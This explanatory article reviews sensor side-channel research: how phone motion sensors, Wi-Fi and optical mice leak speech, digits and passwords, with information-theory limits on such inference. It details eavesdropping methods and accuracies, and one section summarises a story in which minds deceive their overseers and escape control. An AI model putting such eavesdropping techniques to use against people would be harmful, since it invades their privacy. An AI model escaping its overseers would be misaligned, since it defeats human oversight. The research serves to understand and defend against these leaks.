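# What AI models can infer from ordinary sensor data: speech, typing, location and the choices of an AI agent

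## What is a side channel in sensor data?

A smartphone has a microphone and an accelerometer, a chip that measures how the phone moves. An app needs the user's consent to record from the microphone but not to read the accelerometer. A game that has been denied the microphone can therefore still read the accelerometer while a caller's voice plays through the phone's loudspeaker. Each word shakes the phone slightly, so the readings contain a faint, incomplete trace of the call. Google appears to take the leak seriously. When an Android user turns off the microphone for the whole phone, the system also slows down the motion sensors, according to Google's *Explain access to more sensitive information*.

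A side channel is a physical or digital trace that reveals information a system's designers did not mean it to give out. Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks*, describe three parts: a target, a channel and an attacker. The target is whatever the attacker wants to learn about. Its operation disturbs the channel, and the attacker observes the disturbance and infers its cause. In their example, a person types on a touchscreen, each tap jolts the phone, and an app detects the jolts through the accelerometer. The phone's software works as intended throughout. An app that exploits a programming error to read another app's memory gets the data directly, so Spreitzer and colleagues do not count that as a side channel. They also exclude listening for the names of familiar Wi-Fi networks that phones broadcast unencrypted, because the message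 itself contains the names.

Getting from the trace to the secret takes inference, which means working out a fact that nobody stated or recorded directly. Passing that fact on is a separate act, called disclosure. Mysk's *iPhone Apps Can Tell Many Things About You Through the Accelerometer* (2021), a blog post on phone privacy, gives the hypothetical example of two strangers on a bus with the same social app open. Only one shares her location with the app. Both phones record the same stops and swerves, so the app's operator could infer that the other passenger is in the same place. If the app then suggested the two to each other as friends, it would also be disclosing something.

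How feasible such eavesdropping is depends on what the eavesdropper has, knows and can do. Security researchers state their assumptions about this in a threat model. *ARMOUR US* (Long, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study of sensor use by Android apps, assumes an installed app that secretly collects sensor data and can run on the screen or in the background. Such an app relies on zero-permission sensors, which apps can read without asking the user. Other threat models assume the eavesdropper has much more, such as recordings of the same victim typing known text, or a copy of the victim's exact phone. An accuracy figure obtained under those assumptions may not hold when the eavesdropper is a stranger's game from an app store.

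### What the sensors measure

An accelerometer contains a tiny weight on silicon springs. When the phone speeds up, slows down or tilts, the weight shifts against its frame, and the chip converts the shift into a reading along each of three axes. Google's *Motion sensors* gives the relation as A = −g − (1/m)ΣF, where g is gravity, m is the mass and ΣF is the sum of the forces on the sensor. Gravity is always present, so a phone lying still on a table shows 9.81 metres per second squared and a phone in free fall shows zero. App developers use the reading for tasks such as turning the screen or detecting a shake. The side channel exists because a finger on the glass, a footstep, a bus engine and a loudspeaker all add to ΣF, and the chip reports their combined effect.

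A phone's gyroscope measures how fast the phone rotates around each of three axes. It usually contains a tiny vibrating structure that rotation pushes sideways and that outside vibration can also disturb. Games use the gyroscope for steering, but a tap near one corner of the screen also tips the phone towards that corner, so the direction of this very small rotation gives a clue to where the finger landed.

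A phone's light sensor measures only a single number, the brightness of the surroundings in lux, so that the phone can adjust its screen. That number also changes when a hand passes over the phone, somebody switches on a lamp, or the screen's light reflects off whatever is in front of it.

A Wi-Fi receiver can work as a rough motion detector, even though it isn't sold as a sensor. Radio waves from a router reach it along many paths, some straight and some reflected off walls, furniture and people. To decode the data, the receiver has to estimate how those paths have distorted the signal. That estimate changes when a person walks across the room, even if they aren't carrying a device.

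A single reading from any of these devices reveals very little. Apple's *Device sensors*, a guide for app developers, warns that a large set of samples may be sensitive even when the individual samples are not. Its example is the pedometer, which uses accumulated motion readings to produce step counts. Apple classes step counts as personal health data.

### Sampling rate

A sensor does not record continuously. It takes readings at intervals, and the sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). The rate puts a ceiling on the vibrations that the data can show. A vibration swings one way and then the other, and to register both halves of the swing the sensor needs at least two readings per cycle. The highest frequency it can represent is thus half the sampling rate:

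highest frequency = sampling rate ÷ 2

With 200 readings a second, the data can represent vibrations only up to 100 Hz.

Sensor data can't faithfully represent vibrations faster than half the sampling rate, but some of their energy can still appear in the data at lower frequencies unless the chip filters it out first. Engineers call this aliasing. For example, when a sensor takes 200 readings a second, a 130 Hz hum produces the same pattern of readings as a 70 Hz hum (200 minus 130), so the two can't be distinguished from the readings alone.

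Since Android 12, ordinary Android apps have been limited to 200 motion readings a second. In *Accelerometer sampling rate limits for third-party iOS apps*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirms a limit of about 100 for iPhone apps and attributes it to the burden of waking the processor so often, without mentioning privacy. At that rate, an iPhone app can use the accelerometer to measure vibrations only up to about 50 Hz, half the sampling rate. A microphone commonly takes 48,000 readings a second. Google compares a typical accelerometer, which takes 100 readings a second on three axes, with a camera that sends 25 frames a second, each with eight million pixels in three colours. That works out at 300 numbers a second for the accelerometer and 600 million for the camera.

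### How a model learns to read the traces

Vibration data are hard to read when plotted against time, so researchers often convert them into a spectrogram, a picture of how much of each frequency is present at each moment. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, computes the strength of each frequency in each slice, and sets the results side by side as columns. Time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows strength. A steady hum appears as a horizontal line and a knock as a vertical streak. For an accelerometer read 200 times a second, the top edge is at 100 Hz.

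Longer slices of the signal separate frequencies more finely but blur together everything that happens within each slice. A slice a tenth of a second long can separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart, while a one-second slice can separate frequencies 1 Hz apart. Spectrograms are useful because they turn vibration data into images, and image-recognition software is very good.

A machine-learning model does the recognising. It is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. In the simplest arrangement, it learns from stretches of sensor data that somebody has labelled with the right answer, such as a jolt labelled "7". The model takes in one stretch and produces a score for each possible label. Training software compares the scores with the right answer and shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have given the right label a higher score. After enough repetitions,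 the model scores the training examples well. Researchers then test it on examples they held back, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones.

Given a thousand unlabelled taps on ten number keys, a program can sort them into ten groups by similarity, but it can't tell from the taps alone which group is the 7. To identify the keys, it needs other information, such as how often each letter appears in ordinary English if the taps are typed text. Software can also train a model on unlabelled data by hiding part of a recording and adjusting the model until it fills the gap correctly. A model that has learned the usual patterns in the data this way may then need only a few labelled examples.

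The threat model depends on which kind of learning the eavesdropper uses. For labelled learning, the eavesdropper needs readings with the answers attached, from the victim or from other people with similar phones, while unlabelled learning requires only the readings, which any popular app could gather in bulk.

### From cipher machines to phones

Side channels were known decades before smartphones. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an encrypting teletype caused spikes on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, and that the spikes revealed the decrypted text. In 1956 the British security service MI5 used sound against Egyptian cipher machines in an operation codenamed ENGULF. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, described it in *Spycatcher*, his 1987 memoir with Paul Greengrass. Histories disagree about where to begin. *A Study on Power Side Channels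 on Mobile Devices* (2015) cites the same book but dates the first official record to 1965.

Academic work on side channels grew rapidly in the 1990s with research on smart cards, the chips in bank cards. The target was nearly always a cryptographic key, which researchers recovered by timing a card's calculations or measuring the power it drew. Spreitzer and colleagues note that the attacker had to have the card in hand at that stage. Research on keyboards broadened the range of targets. In 2004, Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal of IBM trained a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, to tell keyboard keys apart by their sound.

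Phones then let attackers collect sensor data through an app, without separate equipment or physical presence. Spreitzer and colleagues date the more sophisticated phone attacks from around 2010 and attribute them partly to people carrying phones everywhere, leaving them switched on and installing apps without much thought. Cai and Chen presented one of the first such studies, *TouchLogger*, in 2011. Their slides listed microphones, cameras and GPS as privacy-sensitive and raised the question of whether motion sensors were too. Using only the phone's orientation data, their app correctly inferred more than 70% of the keys that users typed on a number-only screen keyboard. Guessing among ten keys would be right about 10% of the time, so the data clearly revealed something about what was typed, though *Practicality of Accelerometer Side Channels* (2012) notes that the result came from controlled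 settings. The first experiment on speech with a phone's gyroscope followed in 2014.

### Which phone sensors need permission

Phone operating systems protect data by isolating each app in its own sandbox and making it request permission to use resources outside that sandbox. Android sorts permissions by how much harm they could do. It grants "normal" permissions automatically on installation and asks the user to approve "dangerous" ones. The iPhone's operating system, iOS, works similarly, and its prompt includes the developer's explanation of why the app needs access.

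| Sensor | Android app | iPhone app |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone, camera, location | User must agree | User must agree |
| Accelerometer, gyroscope | No prompt | No prompt |
| Step counter | User must agree (since Android 10) | User must agree |
| Light sensor | No prompt | Available through a research framework that requires authorisation |

Android adds two conditions for motion sensors. Since Android 9, an app in the background can read them only if it runs a "foreground service", which displays a notice that does not mention sensors. An app that wants more than 200 readings a second must also declare a permission, but Android grants it without asking the user. Long and colleagues found these policies unchanged from Android 12 to Android 15. Google's list of changes in Android 17 includes a new permission for contacting other devices on the local network but nothing on motion sensors.

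Apple's documentation is harder to interpret. The current table of sensors marks the usage description, the text shown in the permission prompt, as "Not required" for the accelerometer and gyroscope. Yet Apple's *Core Motion* tells developers to supply one for "motion and fitness data", and older design guidance mentions a permission request for motion data in general. Most likely, the prompt covers processed results but not raw readings. Apple's *Resolving the Privacy-Sensitive Data App Rejection* supports this reading, since it ties the description to the component that reports activities such as walking.

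If so, both systems require permission to read the step count but not to read the data from which an app with a suitable model can compute it. Mysk made this point about the iPhone in 2021, noting that published algorithms do the same job as the protected pedometer.

Since iOS 13, a website has had to ask the user's permission before reading an iPhone's motion sensors, even though the same company's installed app doesn't have to ask. A 2025 bug report to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, describes the same prompt on iOS 26. On Android, only Brave blocked motion data by default when Mysk tested five browsers in 2022.

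Many apps use this open access to sensors. Long and colleagues ran 1,398 popular Android apps for 15 seconds in the foreground and 15 in the background, without interacting with them. On a phone with Android 10, 46.1% of the apps read the accelerometer, gyroscope or magnetometer (the compass sensor); on another phone with Android 12, 41.7% did. These figures are minimums, because some apps that had not read the sensors began to do so after a user signed in or tapped a button. The researchers also checked 150 of the apps by hand and found that none explained, in the app or on its store page, why it used these sensors.

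Some apps read motion sensors for mundane reasons. In 2021 Mysk found that Facebook's iPhone app read the accelerometer constantly, apparently so that users could shake the phone to report a problem, and that it continued after a user switched the feature off. By September 2022 Facebook had fixed this by having iOS report shakes instead. Other uses are closer to surveillance. About 49% of the sensor-reading apps in Long and colleagues' sample contained software from AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company. The software records half a second of sensor data and condenses it into a code for matching users and devices. These findings don't show that any app recovers speech or passwords, but a study of sensor access could not easily rule this out, because an app can send raw readings to its company's servers, where outsiders cannot see what the company computes from them.

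## What limits an inference, and what does a stronger model add?

A company that collects sensor readings can run any model on them, now or years later, but the readings contain only a fixed amount of information about any one secret. Information theory, introduced by Claude Shannon in 1948, measures that amount in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so three bits are enough to pick one key out of eight. Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits an observer still needs to identify the secret.

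Mutual information is the average amount by which a reading lowers the entropy of a secret:

mutual information = H(secret) − H(secret, given the reading)

Suppose a phone keypad has eight equally likely keys, four on each side, and the phone's gyroscope shows only whether a tap tipped the phone left or right. The reading reduces the uncertainty about which key was tapped from three bits to two, so the mutual information is one bit. The best guess is now right one time in four instead of one in eight.

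### Why processing cannot add information

By the data processing inequality, the output of a model that works only on the reading can't have more mutual information with the secret than the reading itself has. On the keypad, all four left-hand keys produce the same reading, so no program can tell them apart.

Aliasing has the same effect in real sensors, as with the 130 Hz and 70 Hz hums. A model could still give the right answer if it also had a list of the machines in the building and only one hummed at either frequency. The information needed to choose between the two frequencies would then come from the list, not the accelerometer. A second sensor can help in the same way, and the limit then applies to both readings together.

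The amount of information a sensor supplies limits how accurate any inference from it can be. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate based on the uncertainty that remains after the sensor's reading. If someone types symbols chosen at random from 27 equally likely ones, and a sensor supplies two bits about each, no method can get more than about 62% of them right on average. The achievable accuracy may be far lower. A sensor that narrows each symbol down to a group of seven also supplies about two bits, but the best guess is then right only one time in seven.

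Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a sensor occasionally reveals a whole secret. If a sensor reveals a random 64-bit password in full one time in a thousand and otherwise reveals nothing, the mutual information is only 0.064 bits, but the chance of guessing the password rises from almost zero to about one in a thousand. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) favours a worst-case measure based on how many times likelier a correct guess becomes. Here that is about 2^54 times, or 54 bits. The paper leaves open whether the worst-case measure is too cautious in practice or mutual information is too optimistic.

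### Wasting less of the signal

Shannon's measure assumes an observer who can carry out any calculation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use intercepted coded messages to show the problem with this assumption. The messages reveal the enemy's plans to someone with unlimited computing power but are nearly worthless to everyone else, even though the mutual information is the same.

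Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a particular set of models. Usable information is how much better the best model in the set predicts the secret with the reading than without it. If the set includes every possible model, this equals mutual information. With a restricted set, processing the data can increase usable information even though it adds nothing by Shannon's measure. For example, decrypting the messages lets an ordinary language program work out the plans, and converting the vibration data to a spectrogram helps an image-recognition model.

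Adding models to the set never increases uncertainty about the secret, provided there is enough data to find the best model. With too little data, a very flexible model may do worse than a simple one.

What counts as noise also depends partly on the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) distinguishes between the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and the content that it can't predict. One example of unpredictable content is the output of pseudorandom number generators, which follows fixed rules but looks random to anyone who can't work them out.

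### How much must the sensor supply?

Stronger models also bring more prior knowledge. Bayes' rule shows how this combines with the evidence from a sensor:

probability of a text, given the reading ∝ probability of the reading, given the text × probability of the text

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A better model of keystroke sounds improves the first factor on the right, and a better model of English improves the second. Suppose someone has typed "th" and the sound of the next key favours W over its neighbour E by two to one. If "the" is 500 times as common as "thw" in English, E becomes the better guess by 250 to one. This correction will usually be right in an email, but it would be wrong in a random password that contained "thw".

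Shannon measured how predictable English text is. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits. In real English some characters are more common than others, which makes them easier to predict and lowers the figure to 4.03 bits. Accounting for the preceding letters lowers it much further.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how much information each letter of English carries by having a person guess a text one letter at a time and recording how many guesses each letter took. Someone who guessed in exactly the same order could rebuild the text from those counts alone, so the counts contain all the information in the text. Most of the counts were ones, which take very few bits to record. When the subject could see the previous 100 letters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess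 at the next letter was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the counts that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, with some sampling error.

| What someone types | Bits per character | Bits in 12 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols from a set of 27 | 4.75 | 57 |
| English, using letter frequencies only | 4.03 | 48 |
| English, with 100 preceding letters known | 0.6 to 1.3 | 7 to 16 |

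A sensor that supplies two bits per keystroke would provide 24 bits for twelve characters. That could be enough to recover the next twelve characters of an English text, although some of those bits would duplicate information already in the context. For the random password, 33 bits would still be missing, leaving about nine billion possibilities that knowledge of English could not narrow down.

Researchers have since used language models to repeat Shannon's guessing game on a much larger scale. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that models' predictions fell within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context and kept improving up to about 10,000. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and longer context seemed to stop helping with poems. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes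 and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used books and scientific documents of about 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Every doubling of the context still made the text easier to predict, though each improvement was roughly a fifth smaller than the one before. An eavesdropper who already has a long stretch of someone's writing therefore needs a little less information from the sensor to infer the next sentence.

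Maurya's master's thesis, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026), tested the difference between predictable and random text. One model ranked the likely keys by their sound, and a language model then chose among them. With the same sound evidence, the share of sentences recovered without error was 42.6% with no language model, 58.7% with the small GPT-2 and 72.8% with the far larger GPT-4.

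Language models raised the share of human-invented passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points. These passwords contained an estimated 28 to 34 bits. The gain was at most 2 to 3 points for random strings of letters and digits, which contained 52 to 75 bits, as we would expect from Shannon's figures. An invented password is therefore less safe from a strong model than its length suggests.

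### What a failed attempt shows

If a weak model can't recover a secret from some data, the failure alone doesn't show whether the data lack the information or the model fails to use it. For example, Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, recovered typed English almost perfectly from keyboard sounds under conditions in which two older decoding methods mostly failed. Stored readings are a particular problem because a company can keep data that look harmless today and try again with every new model.

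Showing that data are harmless requires an upper limit on what any model could infer from them. Chip designers can sometimes calculate such a limit. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) studies chips that disguise secret values by mixing them with random numbers. It computes the mutual information between the secret and what an attacker can measure, then uses Fano's inequality to limit the attacker's success rate. The calculation relies on a precise description of the noise, which the paper assumes follows a bell curve.

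Nobody has such a description for a phone in a coat pocket on a moving bus. Xu and colleagues point out that mutual information is also notoriously difficult to estimate directly from recordings when each one consists of thousands of numbers. For most everyday sensor data, published accuracies therefore give only a lower bound on the information present. We usually don't know how much more a better model could extract, except where physics gives a clear answer, as it does for the two hums.

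### The debate over "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made an extreme case for how much a better mind could extract from data in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that delivers one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which form a grid. Over the following years they work out that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Further grids arrive every ten years and show how the objects move. Eventually people understand the senders well enough to deceive them and escape their control.

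Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that data unrelated to a quantity reveal nothing about it. But he argues that the limit is much higher than people imagine. The arithmetic partly supports him, since 20 well-chosen bits can single out one possibility in a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

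But those bits have to bear on the question, as titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal accepts that a few frames could reveal a lot, including solid objects, three dimensions and perhaps acceleration, but later frames mostly repeat the earlier ones. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A webcam would therefore show apples falling side by side with no sign that masses attract. Many explanations simpler than general relativity would fit the footage, such as a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship.

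Scientists found evidence for general relativity in a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight near the Sun, but they needed precise instruments pointed at the right things. titotal also illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that software with neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's had generated them. Anyone who argues that apples could not exist without general relativity has to account for pictures of apples made without it.

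titotal is right about what the frames can establish. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same video of an apple to within far less than a pixel, so watching it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Anyone who favours general relativity after three frames must have favoured it beforehand, perhaps because it seemed more natural. Some defenders of the story do argue that it would seem so to a mind at home in the mathematics of curved space. That is a disagreement about prior knowledge, and more frames of the apple would not settle it.

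Yudkowsky's literal claim is weaker and easier to defend. The story's ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. General relativity would be among those hypotheses before the first frame arrived. But considering a theory is far from knowing that it is true, and titotal's essay is about the knowledge that would let a superintelligence achieve things.

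An earlier post, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, supported Yudkowsky's view. It cited a Cornell program that found laws of motion in experimental data, and Adam, a robot scientist built by British universities. It argued that if machines could beat people by orders of magnitude on simple problems, a superintelligence was more likely to solve hard ones. These examples show that people overlook patterns in data they already have, but they are weaker evidence for his claim about the apple, because the experiments were set up to produce informative measurements.

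Chaos also puts some information out of reach. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* discusses chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make the motion of much larger objects unpredictable surprisingly soon, however intelligent the observer is. This rules out many forecasts but protects less against eavesdropping, because the word or keystroke has already happened. Whether a model can recover it depends on how much of its trace survived the noise and the sampling.

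## How can speech be recovered without a microphone?

When a phone plays a caller's voice aloud, its loudspeaker vibrates the phone as well as the air, and the vibration travels through the frame and circuit board to the accelerometer. In *Learning-based Practical Smartphone Eavesdropping with Built-in Accelerometer* (2020), Ba, Zheng and colleagues measured how strongly a 200 Hz tone came through on a Samsung S8. At a fifth of full volume, the accelerometer readings along the axis perpendicular to the screen had about 30 times as much power as in silence, and at full volume they had about 500 times as much.

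### What the sensor misses

The sensor captures only part of a voice. The vocal folds in the throat vibrate about 85 to 180 times a second in most men and 165 to 255 times in most women. We hear this rate, called the fundamental frequency, as pitch. The voice also contains overtones at multiples of that frequency, and the mouth strengthens some and weakens others, which is why "ee" and "ah" sound different. Consonants such as "s", "f" and "t" are hisses or bursts of air that don't involve the vocal folds. They have almost no energy below 2,000 Hz, according to Ba and colleagues.

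The fastest phones in their study took 500 accelerometer readings a second, enough to represent vibrations up to 250 Hz. That range covers nearly all of the pitch of speech but few of the overtones and none of the hissing consonants. "Sip" and "tip" differ only in such a consonant, so they may leave almost the same trace. Android's current limit for ordinary apps lowers the ceiling to 100 Hz, and only the lowest voices have a pitch below that.

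Aliasing makes some of the missing sound appear at lower frequencies. *EarSpy* (Mahdad, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study, *Spearphone*, which found that a phone's accelerometer responded to sounds from 100 to 3,300 Hz. The higher frequencies are mixed together, but the mixture still differs from word to word, so a model can learn from it.

The phone's body also changes the trace. Every casing and sensor resonates at its own frequencies, so one sound can leave different traces on two phones. *From Profiling to Parameterization* (2026), a study of accelerometer eavesdropping, calls the result a "device-specific many-to-one projection", meaning that several different sounds can also leave the same trace on one phone.

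A program can separate a voice from most of the vibration caused by hand movements, because that vibration is slower. When Ba and colleagues recorded people walking, climbing stairs and typing messages, nearly all the vibration was below 80 Hz.

### Loudspeakers on a table

The first experiments used a separate loudspeaker. Michalevsky, Nakibly and Boneh (2014), in *Gyrophone*, put a phone on the same table as a loudspeaker with a subwoofer, played recordings of people saying single digits, and read the phone's gyroscope. According to Ba and colleagues, the *Gyrophone* model recognised 65% of the digits when it had been trained on the same person's voice and 26% when it had not, compared with about 10% for guessing. Michalevsky and colleagues concluded that apps and websites without microphone access could eavesdrop on speech "in the vicinity of the phone".

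That conclusion suggested that a phone lying nearby could pick up a conversation. Anand and Saxena tested this in *Speechless* (2018). They used one phone, a Nexus 5, and varied the sound source and what lay between it and the phone.

The first test used the original arrangement, a loudspeaker and a phone on one table, with sound at 99 decibels. (Decibels measure loudness, and each increase of ten means ten times the power.) The accelerometer's vertical readings swung by up to 7 metres per second squared, compared with about 0.1 in a quiet room. Test tones registered about equally well at one foot and at four. The gyroscope picked up loud tones but showed no visible trace of speech.

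Then they moved the loudspeaker onto a separate surface and left the volume as it was. Sound still reached the phone through the air, but neither sensor visibly reacted. A laptop on the same table produced a faint response to low tones and none to speech, and a second phone's loudspeaker produced no response. Finally, ten people read out digits 10 centimetres from the phone, first in a normal voice and then as loudly as they could, and the sensors showed no response even to the loudest speech.

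Anand and Saxena argued that the table had probably carried the vibrations in *Gyrophone* and that the air had contributed little. They concluded that motion sensors threaten speech privacy only in limited situations.

Their method could have missed a weak signal, because they compared the size of the swings and inspected the spectrum by eye. They acknowledged that machine learning might find more in the shared-surface cases. But Ba and colleagues later reached the same result for sound in the air. They took a phone into a bar, a crowded bus station and a metro station, and its accelerometer barely reacted. They also played tones from another phone 10 centimetres away on a different table and found no reproducible response.

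### The phone's own loudspeaker

*Speechless* left out the case where a phone's sensors pick up its own loudspeaker. Two teams then tried this independently. One, which included Anand and Saxena themselves, produced Spearphone in 2019. Mahdad and colleagues give Spearphone's best results as 99% for recognising a speaker's gender and 80% for recognising digits.

The other team, Ba and colleagues, built AccelEve, which turns accelerometer readings into spectrograms and passes them to an image-recognition model. They played 10,000 recordings of single digits by 20 speakers through a phone lying on a table, and the model identified 78% of the digits. The right digit was among its five best guesses 99% of the time.

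Ba and colleagues compare this 78% with the 26% from *Gyrophone* and describe their results as user-independent. But they split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so the model had probably learned from all 20 voices. *Gyrophone*'s 65% on a familiar voice is a closer comparison. When Ba and colleagues reduced the readings to 200 a second, as in *Gyrophone*, their accuracy fell to 64%. Handling 20 voices is harder than handling one, so the newer model is probably better, but the improvement is much less than threefold. On phone models missing from the training data, its accuracy fell to between 12% and 26%.

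AccelEve can also search continuous speech for a few chosen words. In 200 short sentences from four volunteers, it detected each of eight words, such as "password" and "credit", 88% to 100% of the time, and wrongly flagged other words less than 1.5% of the time. A second model reconstructed audio of each sentence with the vowels but not the hissing consonants. Two listeners used this audio to identify false alarms, helped by the context of the whole sentence.

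The most realistic test used 240 phone conversations. In each, a volunteer at the other end gave a random eight-digit password after the words "password is". The system located the word "password" in 85% to 92% of the calls. It then recognised 59% of the digits when the phone lay on a table and about 50% when someone held it. These figures were lower than with played recordings, partly because a phone line degrades the sound.

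At 59% accuracy per digit, the chance of getting all eight right is about 1.5% if the errors are independent, and Ba and colleagues recovered the complete password in only a few conversations. Partial success still helps an attacker because the password is so short. With the phone on a table, the right digit was among the model's top three guesses 84% of the time. Three candidates for each of the eight digits make 6,561 possible passwords instead of 100 million, although the correct one would be among them only about a quarter of the time.

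These experiments resolve part of the objection in *Speechless*, because the phone's body connects the loudspeaker to the accelerometer and the eavesdropper doesn't need a shared table. The finding about live speech still applies. An app that reads the accelerometer can pick up speech the phone plays, such as the other person on a call, a voice message or spoken directions from a map, but not the voice of the phone's owner or other people in the room. Such an app on the other person's phone could pick up the owner's words if that phone plays them aloud.

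### From a list of words to free speech

A model that can only choose among ten digits will output a digit even if the caller says "Tuesday". *AccEar* (Hu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by reconstructing the sound and leaving listeners to work out the words. It trains two models against each other. One converts the accelerometer's spectrogram into a full spectrogram of speech, and the other learns to distinguish these reconstructions from real speech. Training continues until the second model can no longer tell them apart.

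The accelerometer never recorded most of the higher frequencies, so the model fills them in from what it learned in training, such as which hiss usually accompanies a certain low-frequency pattern in a particular person's speech. This makes up for the missing data only as long as the person's speech follows the patterns the model learned.

Hu and colleagues used recordings of 16 public figures, half speaking English and half Chinese. For eight of them, including Bill Gates and Jane Goodall, they trained a separate model on 1.4 to 4.1 hours of each person's speech. They then played new passages, which had few words in common with the training speech, through a phone that sat on a table and took 500 readings a second. Twenty volunteers listened to the reconstructions, and the average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) was 13.4%. The volunteers also heard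 the original recordings, which may have helped them.

This is a far stronger result than recognising digits, but it depends on having hours of the victim's voice, which are easy to get for a celebrity but harder for a stranger who phones. Hu and colleagues also tested speakers whose voices were new to the model, but they did not report how many words listeners understood. They measured only how much the reconstructed spectrum differed from the original, and treated a score below 8 as good enough for speech-recognition software. The new speakers' averages were below 8, but in the paper's example of a reconstruction that scored between 7 and 8, about a quarter of the words were missing. Most of the missing words were short, such as "it" and "was", so a listener could still follow the gist.

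Reconstructed speech can also contain errors that a listener cannot notice. In one of the paper's examples, "you might be all over the world" came out as "are be all over the world". A listener can notice that mistake because the phrase is ungrammatical, but a wrong digit or name would sound as natural as the right one.

### Calls held to the ear

Most people hold the phone to their ear for a private call, so the sound comes from the ear speaker, a small speaker at the top of the phone. It is much quieter than the loudspeaker, and Ba and colleagues excluded it because it hardly affected the accelerometer. Mahdad and colleagues tested it after manufacturers began fitting larger speakers at the top of the phone to give stereo sound. The ear speaker left almost no visible trace on an older OnePlus 3T, but a repeated word was faintly visible on the newer OnePlus 7T. They chose the OnePlus 7T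 and OnePlus 9 for the full experiment because these were the loudest phones they measured.

A seated person held the phone in the normal calling position while its ear speaker played recorded speech. On the OnePlus 7T, the best model recognised the speaker's gender 98.66% of the time with recordings of ten German actors, but 79% of the time with a larger English set of four speakers. On the OnePlus 9, the results for the same two sets were 89% and 78%.

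For digits, the best accuracy was 56% on the OnePlus 7T and 42% on the OnePlus 9. These percentages count only the digits that the software first detected in the readings. On the OnePlus 7T it detected 788 of 1,500, so the system correctly recognised about 30% of all the digits played. On the OnePlus 9 it recognised about 17%.

Another doubt is that Mahdad and colleagues played all the recordings from one category, such as one speaker, before moving on to the next. A person's grip on a phone shifts slowly during a long session, so a model could learn to recognise the grip instead of the voice. Some of the results fit this explanation. Filtering out only the slowest movements removed much of the information that the models used, although the vibrations of speech are far faster. Models that used summary statistics of the readings told three speakers apart 91% of the time, but a model that used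 spectrograms did so only 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The spectrogram model may have had too few training examples. It still recognised gender 80% and 70% of the time on the two sets of recordings, compared with 50% for guessing. The ear speaker therefore probably reveals something about who is calling, but the evidence for 98% accuracy is weak.

The table sets out the phone results by task, because an accuracy figure means little without the number of possible answers.

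| Task | Study | Sound source | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Mahdad and colleagues | Ear speaker | 2 | 78–99% |
| Speaker | Michalevsky and colleagues | Loudspeaker on the same table | 10 | 50% |
| Speaker | Ba and colleagues | Phone's loudspeaker | 20 | 70% |
| Speaker | Mahdad and colleagues | Ear speaker | 3 or 4 | 62–91% |
| Digits | Michalevsky and colleagues | Loudspeaker on the same table | About 10 | 26% for a new voice, 65% for a known one |
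| Digits | Ba and colleagues | Phone's loudspeaker | 10 | 78% |
| Digits | Mahdad and colleagues | Ear speaker | 10 | 42–56% of digits found |
| Digits and letters | Ba and colleagues | Phone's loudspeaker | 36 | 55% |
| Free speech | Hu and colleagues | Phone's loudspeaker | Unlimited | 13.4% word error rate for known voices |

### A mouse on a vibrating surface

An optical mouse contains a camera that photographs the surface beneath it thousands of times a second. A chip compares each picture with the one before and reports how far the mouse has moved. If a voice makes the desk vibrate, the mouse may report movements even when nobody is touching it. In *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2025) tried to recover speech from these reports with a system they named Mic-E-Mouse.

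Recovering speech with a computer mouse requires an unusually precise one. The best model in the study can register movements of about a thousandth of a millimetre and send 8,000 reports a second. That rate limits it to frequencies below 4,000 Hz, which is still far above the limit of a phone's accelerometer. But each report is very coarse, because a vibration moves the mouse by at most one or two of the smallest steps it can register, and the mouse reports nothing when it detects no movement. Volunteers who listened to the unprocessed signal heard no speech. After a neural network cleaned it up, 16 volunteers misheard about 17% of the words in a selection of samples.

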